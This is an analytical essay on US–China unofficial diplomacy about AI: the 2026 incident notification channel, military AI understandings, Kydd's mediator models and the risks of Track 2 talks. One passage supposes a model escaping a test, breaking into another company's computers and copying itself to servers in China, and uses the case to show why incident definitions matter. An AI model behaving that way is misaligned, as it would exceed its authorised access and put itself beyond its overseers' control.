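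The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, had a related project, CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient communications system for preventing conflict. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the institute, said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published the agreement late that night. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy apparently did not know it was coming, which is some evidence that the institute was not close to the final negotiations. The institute's influence on the channel also gets a D.

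### Did the experts shape the details?

Experts could still have influenced how the channel works. Elmgren and Koh's proposal is the best test of this, because it is specific and appeared at least several weeks before the New York talks.

Elmgren and Koh started from the failures of existing lines. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls between the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice, and the people who answer such lines may not know enough about AI to judge a warning. Elmgren and Koh therefore wanted a civilian channel with technical staff and regular use outside emergencies, so that each side would already know whom to contact and what to say.

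| Question | Elmgren and Koh's proposal | What the governments had announced by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | The United States and China | The United States and China |
| Is a warning compulsory? | No | No published obligation |
| What counts as an incident? | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | No definition, though Bessent had proposed "national security" events |
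| Does it cover attacks by a government? | No, if they are clearly hostile | Not stated |
| Who runs it? | Possibly the two foreign ministries, with technical agencies | Not stated |
| How do both sides keep it working? | Regular exchanges between emergencies | No announced routine |

Both designs are bilateral and voluntary, but almost any warning line that these governments accepted would be too. Comparing how each design defines an incident, which agencies are in charge and how the line is used would reveal much more, and the governments have not published those details.

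The July incidents show why the definition matters. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into another American company's computers, Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably not require Washington to warn Beijing unless the model was spreading or threatening serious damage. Washington might also decide that the incident was not a national security event. A rule that depends only on damage at home would not require a warning even if the model had copied itself to servers in China, where engineers could mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. In that case, a warning in the first hour would be far more useful than one the next day.

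The proposals and the official statements share some wording, but officials may not have taken it from the proposals. Elmgren and Koh chose "notification" over "reporting" because "reporting" sounded like a regulatory duty. Washington was also seeking a "notification mechanism", according to Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026). American officials could have taken the term from IAPS, or from a 2014 memorandum between the two countries' defence ministries on notifying each other of major military activities, which already used it. Xiao's phrase about "communication mechanisms" also resembles the September announcement, but it is the natural way to describe such a line.

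The claim that IAPS or Xiao shaped the channel therefore gets a D for now. The grade could rise if the two governments publish a protocol with some of the proposal's less obvious features, such as regular exchanges between emergencies or the exclusion of attacks by states. Even then, a researcher would need the drafts to show influence, because officials who studied the old hotlines could have reached the same conclusions on their own.

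### Testing models before release

The agenda for the new dialogue also resembles earlier unofficial recommendations. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment essay published in May had recommended that they start with testing for extreme risks, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It noted that most such tests were not standardised and that a model can change after its release, so a passed test is in some ways less reassuring for a model than for a car.

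The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations had the closest connection to the 2026 talks of any intermediary. Bessent, who led the talks, announced part of their agenda in a speech to the committee. A year earlier, the committee had helped to write its digital economy dialogue's recommendation for official talks on compatible testing methods. Members of the dialogue had also discussed how the two governments could communicate more.

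The connection does not show that the National Committee influenced the official agenda. Many people had recommended testing as a subject, and Washington had its own reasons to choose it after Bessent called for the government to review new models at home. Administration officials also give speeches at the committee because people who care about China attend. The speech was a natural occasion to thank the committee for the idea, but the report of it mentions no thanks. The claim that the committee's dialogue put testing on the official agenda gets a D. Its delegates could easily raise that grade by publishing whom they briefed in Washington and Beijing after October 2025.

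AI companies also tried to influence the agenda. Two industry sources said before the Beijing summit that insiders were advising the administration to seek narrow deals on specific risks, modelled on the 2024 Lima statement about nuclear weapons, rather than one sweeping agreement. The governments did choose narrow steps, but Xiao was recommending the same approach in China, and neither government seemed willing to attempt anything larger. The sources did not claim that the advice had worked, so its influence also gets a D.

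### What did Trump and Xi agree about military AI?

The most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting is also the least well documented. On 20 November, the day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement in several ways that would have different effects.

He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Suppose an AI system on a warship detects an incoming missile and shoots it down before any sailor can react. The first version would prohibit this, but the last would allow it because firing at one missile is not a major operation. The last version would also allow a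 general to order an offensive and then let machines choose every target.

If the last version is accurate, the presidents promised very little, since it is hard to imagine either of them letting a machine start a war. That version would still extend the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons and could give negotiators a basis for discussing which smaller decisions also need a human. No known Chinese statement confirms the agreement in any of these forms. Xi's call for human control of AI is compatible with all of them, but he had said much the same in Washington in September, before anyone reported a military agreement.

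The principle resembles the Brookings and Tsinghua teams' earlier agreement on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons. But the teams were discussing the use of weapons, while Bessent mostly described decisions to act. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, had made more specific suggestions just before the Beijing summit. He wanted to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. The presidents did neither in Shenzhen, at least in Bessent's account, and instead extended the principle to conventional forces.

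The claim that unofficial talks produced the Shenzhen understanding gets a D. American policy already required human judgement over the use of force, and the two governments had already set a precedent in the Lima statement. Both had declined a more detailed text on human responsibility for military AI at the conference in Spain that February. A Chinese account of what Xi accepted in Shenzhen would help show whether his position had changed since February or whether Bessent had described a general remark about human control as an agreement.

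## When do governments trust an intermediary, and when do they have reason not to?

Between the official AI talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026, American officials had few ways to check what unofficial contacts told them about China. If a professor came back from Beijing and reported that Chinese leaders would reject a particular deal, an official deciding whether to believe the report had to consider both how much the professor knew and what the professor wanted.

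### Why a peacemaker may lack credibility

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that neutrality can destroy a mediator's credibility when the mediator warns one side that the other would rather fight than accept the present situation. Many diplomats, by contrast, assume that a good mediator has to be neutral.

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent Vernon Walters, who had looked for a way to reach the Chinese in Paris twelve years earlier, to warn General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give the same warning if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while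 Russian officials were warning Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. By Kydd's account, Russia was believable because it sympathised with Serbia and would not have urged a retreat unless it thought one necessary. (He acknowledges that another scholar doubts both Russia's sympathy by that stage and the importance of the threat.)

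In Kydd's model, one side is content with the status quo and has to decide how much to offer a rival that may be dissatisfied with it. A larger concession lowers the risk of a fight but is unnecessary if the rival is bluffing. The mediator has imperfect evidence about the rival's resolve and chooses what to report.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the mediator's motives matter. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is resolved, meaning that it will abandon negotiations on AI incidents unless it gets a certain concession. Washington would lose 40 points by making the concession and 100 if the talks collapsed. Refusing carries an expected loss of 30 points, so without further information Washington refuses. A mediator then obtains evidence about whether Beijing is resolved, and this kind of evidence is right 80% of the time.

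- If Washington knows she is honest and she reports that Beijing is resolved, its estimate rises from 30% to 63%, which is (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). Washington makes the concession.
- If she reports that Beijing is bluffing, the estimate falls to 10%, which is (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7). Washington refuses.
- If she cares only about preventing a collapse, she says Beijing is resolved whatever her evidence shows. Washington knows this, so its estimate stays at 30% and it refuses, as it would have done without her.

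An honest mediator would cut the chance of a collapse from 30% to 6%, because the talks would fail only if Beijing was resolved and the mediator's evidence wrongly suggested it was bluffing. A mediator who cared only about peace would not reduce the chance at all.

A mediator who loses nothing when Washington concedes will lie if her evidence suggests that Beijing is bluffing. An honest report would lead Washington to refuse, leaving a 10% risk of collapse, whereas a false warning that Beijing is resolved would remove that risk. A mediator who shares Washington's stake would lose 40 points from a needless concession but only about 10 on average from honesty, so she tells the truth. She also tells the truth when Beijing seems resolved, because she would lose 40 points if Washington conceded and 63 if it refused. But if she sympathised with Washington so strongly that a concession would lose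 her 80 points, she would hide evidence that Beijing was resolved. In this example, Washington can believe her only if she would lose between about 10 and 63 points from a concession.

The mediator needs evidence beyond what Beijing tells her, because a government that bluffs its rival will also bluff the mediator. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay likewise find that passing on information has no effect unless the mediator has an independent source. This limits what a state can achieve by relaying a government's threats. It matters less when the state relays an offer, because the other side can accept it and see whether the sender keeps its word.

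Kydd argues that good mediators are rare because the people who know a government best have often come to share its preferences. Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge whether they would fight, but it also made him useless to the Argentines.

National teams at a Track 2 meeting partly avoid this problem. A retired American general reports to Pentagon officials who know he shares their stake, and a Tsinghua scholar can do the same with officials at the Chinese foreign ministry. Kydd concedes that his model may seem to describe an adviser rather than a mediator, so it fits these experts better than it fits a host like Switzerland. The statistical support is weaker. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones, but Regan studied military and economic interventions, not mediation.

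### Building trust requires a different mediator

A government may also need to know whether its rival will keep a bargain. Washington and Beijing are both safer if both report their AI incidents, but if only one does, it exposes its weaknesses and learns nothing in return. *The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005), a working paper that became a 2006 article, models a mediator who tries to reassure two sides in this position.

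Each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A side that cooperates alone loses *a*, and the side that cheats it gains *b*. Kydd calls a side trustworthy if *b* is no more than 1, so that it would not gain by cheating a willing partner. Even a trustworthy side may hold back if it doubts the other. If θ is the chance that the partner will cooperate, cooperation is worthwhile when:

θ − (1 − θ)*a* ≥ θ*b*

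If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, θ must be at least two-thirds. Two governments that would both honour an incident agreement could therefore fail to make one because each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other would honour it.

A mediator with evidence about both sides could vouch for each to the other. Suppose she values success at 1, thinks one government is 40% likely to cheat, and expects the other to follow her advice. If she does not care whether one government cheats the other, she will vouch, because vouching gives her a 60% chance of success and a warning gives her none. She would do the same for any government, so the listener learns nothing from her endorsement. If she counts a betrayal as a loss of 2, vouching is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so she gives the warning. She would still vouch for a government with a 10% chance of cheating (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7), so her endorsement is now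 evidence that a government is less likely to cheat.

Kydd calls this mediator "exploitation averse", meaning that she would rather have no deal than let either side cheat the other. A mediator who favoured Beijing could honestly warn Beijing about Washington, but Washington could not rely on her assurances about Beijing.

| | Warning about resolve (2003) | Building trust (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| What the listener does not know | Whether the rival would rather fight than accept the status quo | Whether the rival would cheat |
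| Whom the listener can believe | A mediator who shares the listener's stake, within limits | A mediator who prefers no deal to either side cheating |
| A mediator who only wants to avoid conflict | Not credible | Not credible in a single encounter |
| A mediator who favours one side | Credible to that side | Not credible to both sides, unless the bias is moderate and the relationship continues |

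The models disagree about bias because they allow for different kinds of mediator. In the 2003 model, the mediator either wants what one side wants or does not care about the issue. In the later model, she can prefer a compromise, which in a sense makes her biased towards both sides. She also must not fear conflict so much that she would say anything to prevent it.

Reputation can make up for some bias. A mediator who expects more work has a reason not to vouch for a cheat, because governments would stop using her if she did. Kydd contrasts the Scandinavian countries and long-serving United Nations mediators, who expect to mediate again, with President Clinton at the Camp David summit of 2000. Clinton had an enormous amount to gain from success there and little prospect of another chance. By this reasoning Switzerland and Singapore should be fairly reliable, since both hope to go on hosting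 talks, although neither has yet had to vouch for Washington or Beijing on AI.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue depends less on trust of this kind. In Hass and Edelman's conversation, Edelman described its context as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He said the American and Chinese governments do not trust each other on AI, but both worry that it could lead them into a war neither intended. He compared this to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could sometimes discuss their security despite their hostility.

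Mutual interest best supports cooperation when a betrayal would do little harm. In the example above, if the loss to a side that cooperates alone falls from 1 to 0.1, the confidence it needs falls from 67% to 17%. When teams compare definitions, one that explains what it means by "autonomous weapon" loses little if the other is insincere. Reporting a failure in a military AI system could do the reporting side far more harm, so mutual interest alone may not be enough to justify it.

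### What makes a channel work in practice

An intermediary most obviously needs access to decision-makers, but many channels that had it achieved little. Raymond Aubrac could talk to Ho Chi Minh in person, yet the channel to Hanoi failed. In Southeast Asia, a network of institutes called ASEAN-ISIS began annual consultations with the region's foreign ministers in 1993. It also helped found the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a wider unofficial forum. David Capie's *When does track two matter?* (2010) examined both through interviews, documents and his own observation, and reached a sceptical conclusion about their influence.

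Confidentiality helps, though a channel can survive a leak. Yahya Khan told the American ambassador about his conversation with Zhou Enlai, and the opening to China still went ahead. But the news stayed within the US government, and a newspaper report might have done more damage. Private participants also have to work without their governments' secrets. A chapter in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*, edited by Ball and Guan, recounts that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Asian governments brought trusted academics into their own closed meetings on terrorism. They avoided Track 2 meetings, where they could not discuss anything classified, and those meetings dealt largely in generalities. Governments could easily avoid unofficial talks about the most dangerous abilities of AI models for the same reason, and those talks could be just as general.

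The Cold War record supports the view that intermediaries need technical competence. None of the Americans who signed the black-box proposal in 1962 was a seismologist, and Kennedy's own scientists wanted many more stations. The team that went to Kazakhstan in 1986 was made up of seismologists who could install the instruments and interpret the results. Much of the comparable expertise in AI is in companies. Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with Chinese participants in unofficial talks, included a researcher from Alibaba's research institute and discussed how industry could contribute its experience.

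Stable membership is useful but not essential, since the NRDC and the Soviet Academy signed their agreement in the same month as the workshop that led to it. Long acquaintance can also make participants less useful at home. RAND's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) considers how dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia socialised participants into thinking about security more cooperatively. Organisers partly hope for this, but an official may come to distrust an expert who has spent ten years with the other side, much as Galtieri distrusted Haig.

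Money is most likely to compromise a channel when the funder has a stake in the result. The Grandview talks on strategic stability receive support from CUSEF, a foundation started by Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first leader under Chinese rule. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down CUSEF's money for a China centre after critics pointed to the foundation's ties to the Chinese state. Andrew Forrest, an Australian whose foundation helped pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, made his fortune selling iron ore to China, so he has an interest in peace between China and the United States, Australia's main ally, but no obvious interest in how experts define loss of control.

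Public money brings different risks. Governments and foundations had cut their support for Southeast Asia's unofficial dialogues by 1998, after the region's financial crisis. In March 2025 the Trump administration dismissed most of the staff of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress had created to be independent. A dialogue with several funders is safer from sudden cuts and less beholden to any one funder.

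The last condition is that both governments consent. Moscow's permission alone was enough to bring American seismologists to Kazakhstan, but not to end nuclear testing. A government can also privately obstruct exchanges it has publicly agreed to. In June 2024 Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador in Beijing, told The Wall Street Journal that China had interfered with 61 public events since the Woodside summit, by pressing Chinese citizens to stay away or intimidating those who came. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation and said that Washington was the one obstructing exchanges.

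### The autonomy dilemma

Intermediaries find it hard to have access to a government and stay independent of it. Herman Joseph Kraft, a Philippine political scientist, called this the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 essay that Ball and Guan reprinted. An unofficial group close to a government gets inside information, and officials listen to its ideas. But the group depends on those officials, so it has a reason not to offend them. Its advice becomes less critical and eventually less useful to them.

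Kraft's main example was the ASEAN-ISIS network. In 1997 some of its members drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia, which was about to join ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Other members objected that this would break ASEAN's rule against interfering in a country's internal affairs. Some foreign ministers saw the draft, but the network never issued it.

CSCAP gave up even more to get China to join. Its founders had thought that an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan with China. China would join only if the forum never discussed Taiwan and had no Taiwanese member committee, and the other members agreed. In 2009 China's representatives were still presenting conditions for Taiwanese scholars to attend the general conference, including a list of approved names.

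Governments were also becoming more involved in unofficial diplomacy. An update in Ball and Guan's collection estimated that 20–25% of the Asia-Pacific meetings labelled Track 2 in 2006 were closer to Track 1, because governments organised them, set their agendas or supplied most of the participants. Their involvement made the agendas more relevant to officials but left less room for ideas that officials were not already considering.

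Most Chinese think tanks are close to the government. Tsinghua is a state university, and Western researchers identify the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations as part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Their scholars often write internal reports for officials that foreigners never see. An American who wants an independent opinion should discount what they say, but one who wants to know what Beijing might accept can learn more from them than from a scholar no official reads. By the logic of Kydd's first model, Beijing is also more likely to believe the warnings they bring back about Washington because they are loyal.

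Scholars' ties to government become a problem if the scholars can only repeat official policy, which Washington can read for itself. One test is whether participants disagree with each other or admit something awkward. Lu Chuanying and Xiao Qian disagreed in public about artificial general intelligence, and Jack Shanahan heard Chinese participants admit that China was behind in some areas. Both are encouraging, but a scholar would risk much more by departing from the official position on Taiwan or nuclear weapons.

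American former officials face a different version of the dilemma. Nobody instructs them, but those who hope to return to government have reason to avoid remarks that could embarrass them at a Senate hearing. Their access also changes with elections. Colin Kahl served under Biden, and Hass helped to run Xi's 2015 state visit under Obama. Such people can explain from experience how Washington makes decisions, but a Republican administration has less reason to talk to them. Including former officials from both parties would protect a dialogue's access better than recruiting the most senior people from one.

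### Objections to unofficial channels

Americans disagreed about AI talks with China before the talks began. Semafor reported in May 2026 that some saw value in a channel but were wary of trusting Beijing, that others expected it to backfire, and that the disagreement did not follow party lines. They were debating official talks, but critics have further reasons to worry about unofficial ones.

Private participants can mislead a rival because they are well connected. In 1962, remarks by American scientists and officials led Moscow to expect that Washington would settle for fewer inspections than it actually would. Former officials can also seem to speak for a future government. In 2018 John Kerry, Obama's former secretary of state, said he had met Iran's foreign minister several times since leaving office, while the Trump administration was trying to isolate Iran. Trump called the meetings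 illegal, and Kerry denied coaching the Iranians. Even if Kerry said nothing improper, Tehran could have taken his views as a preview of the next Democratic administration's policy and decided to wait for it.

Banning private contacts would not end such confusion, since officials cause it too. Participants can reduce it by leaving numbers and deadlines to negotiators, or by stating in writing whom they represent, as the NRDC did. The risk is probably greatest when serving advisers speak privately, as Jerome Wiesner did in 1962, so Track 1.5 talks are riskier than Track 2 talks in this respect.

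Governments have firmer grounds to fear spying. In 2017 a man who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, recruited Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer. An American court later sentenced Mallory to 20 years in prison for conspiring to pass on defence secrets. Unofficial AI talks bring together the kind of people intelligence services want to meet. China publishes less about its military AI than the United States does, and it may have more to learn from what Americans let slip in private about their unpublished work.

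Each side collects information at AI dialogues. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defending official AI talks on this ground. She said that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", and that without it the United States would be less able to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities. Her argument is a good answer to Americans who worry that only China benefits, but it would also confirm Beijing's suspicions. Engineers from leading AI laboratories have many more technical secrets to lose than lawyers and diplomats discussing when to issue a warning, so the engineers should probably discuss only published methods.

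Governments may also have reason to distrust the people who pay for and organise the talks. An organiser chooses the guests and the questions, and a company can use a dialogue to learn about its competitors or influence the rules it will have to follow. When AI companies met Chinese experts through the Shaikh Group in 2023, they discussed standards for their own products. Third countries have interests too, and Washington kept quiet about the killing in East Pakistan partly because it needed Pakistan's help in reaching China.

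Excluding everyone with an interest would rule out most people who know the subject. Kydd's models suggest that governments should instead ask what the interest is and whether they can see it. A company that would lose money from an AI disaster may be believable when it warns about one, but less believable when the remedy it proposes would handicap its competitors. Officials can allow for these interests only if organisers disclose who paid, who chose the participants and who wrote the first draft.

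Critics of engagement also suspect that Beijing wants talks mainly to get relief from export controls. They can point to the 2024 talks in Geneva, where Chinese officials complained about American chip restrictions. In unofficial talks, Beijing could persuade influential Americans that safety cooperation is impossible until the controls end, and those Americans would then make that argument in Washington as their own. Sarah Beran told NPR that "the fear of chokepoints" and of "being held back" made AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss, so export controls will come up whatever the agenda.

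However, unofficial participants cannot grant an export licence, and officials can keep the subjects separate, as Jamieson Greer did in New York in September 2026. Kydd's first model also shows why Washington should hardly change its estimate when an American expert who has always opposed chip controls warns that Beijing will walk away unless they are eased. That expert would give the warning whether or not it was true. The same warning from someone who supports the controls deserves more attention. Beijing has reason to apply the same test to Americans who say that safety requires China to accept a permanent lag.

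The last objection is that dialogue can replace action. Governments can point to meetings as proof that they take AI risks seriously while their companies build more powerful systems. Delaying action helps whichever side is gaining ground, and the meetings' calm mood may weaken public pressure for rules. Kraft reported that policymakers had become frustrated with Southeast Asian dialogues that treated talking as an end in itself. RSIS (2025), writing about Myanmar and North Korea, warned that Track 2 "cannot replace decisive political action".

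Participants have a partial answer to this objection. Tsinghua CISS suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk when trust is low, and a segment of its podcast discusses how dialogue can make each side's policy more predictable. An expert who learns why the other side is testing a weapon may be able to prevent an overreaction, even if the meeting produces no agreement. Think tanks also did not cause the long periods in which the American and Chinese governments avoided official AI talks, so the alternative to unofficial dialogue was usually no dialogue. The objection is stronger against dialogues that ask governments for nothing. If a group names the decision it wants and the office that could make it, outsiders can at least see whether years of talks led to that decision.

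### Legal and travel limits

Both governments have laws that restrict these contacts. In the United States, the Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for citizens to correspond without authorization with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the US government. Prosecutors have brought only two indictments, the last in 1852, and have never won a conviction. The act is more useful for making political accusations than for prosecuting people, but it gives participants another reason to say they are not negotiating.

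Export rules affect what technical experts can discuss. Under American law, giving a Chinese citizen controlled technology counts as an export to China, even in a conversation in California. Published research is exempt, so participants can discuss a published paper on testing AI models, but an engineer who explains an unpublished method of making advanced chips may need a licence. A company's legal position can also change between meetings. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Beijing company that had signed the Seoul safety commitments eight months earlier, on its list of restricted entities. Americans can still talk to Zhipu's staff, but the listing gives their lawyers a reason to advise caution.

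China's counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, gives the authorities wide discretion because it covers documents and data "related to national security and interests" without defining those interests. An American researcher who asks a Chinese colleague how the Chinese army tests its AI systems could put both of them at risk. Foreign non-profits must either register an office with the Chinese police or work through a Chinese partner that files the paperwork for each temporary activity. That is one reason American think tanks usually need a partner institution to hold meetings in China.

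Visitors also risk detention. In December 2018, Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States. Days later, China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave who worked for the International Crisis Group, an organisation that tries to prevent wars. China accused him of spying, which his employer denied, and held him for almost three years. In July 2025, the US State Department said that China had stopped an employee of the US patent office from leaving the country after a private visit.

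Travel in the other direction has also become harder. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American authorities had cancelled or reviewed the visas of some Chinese scholars over suspected intelligence links. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States because they might reveal secrets or be detained by American authorities as bargaining chips. Organisers can avoid some of these problems by meeting in places such as Dubai, Munich or Singapore, although a Chinese participant may still need permission to leave China. Meetings have continued despite the restrictions. Samm Sacks told NPR that she had joined several unofficial discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026.
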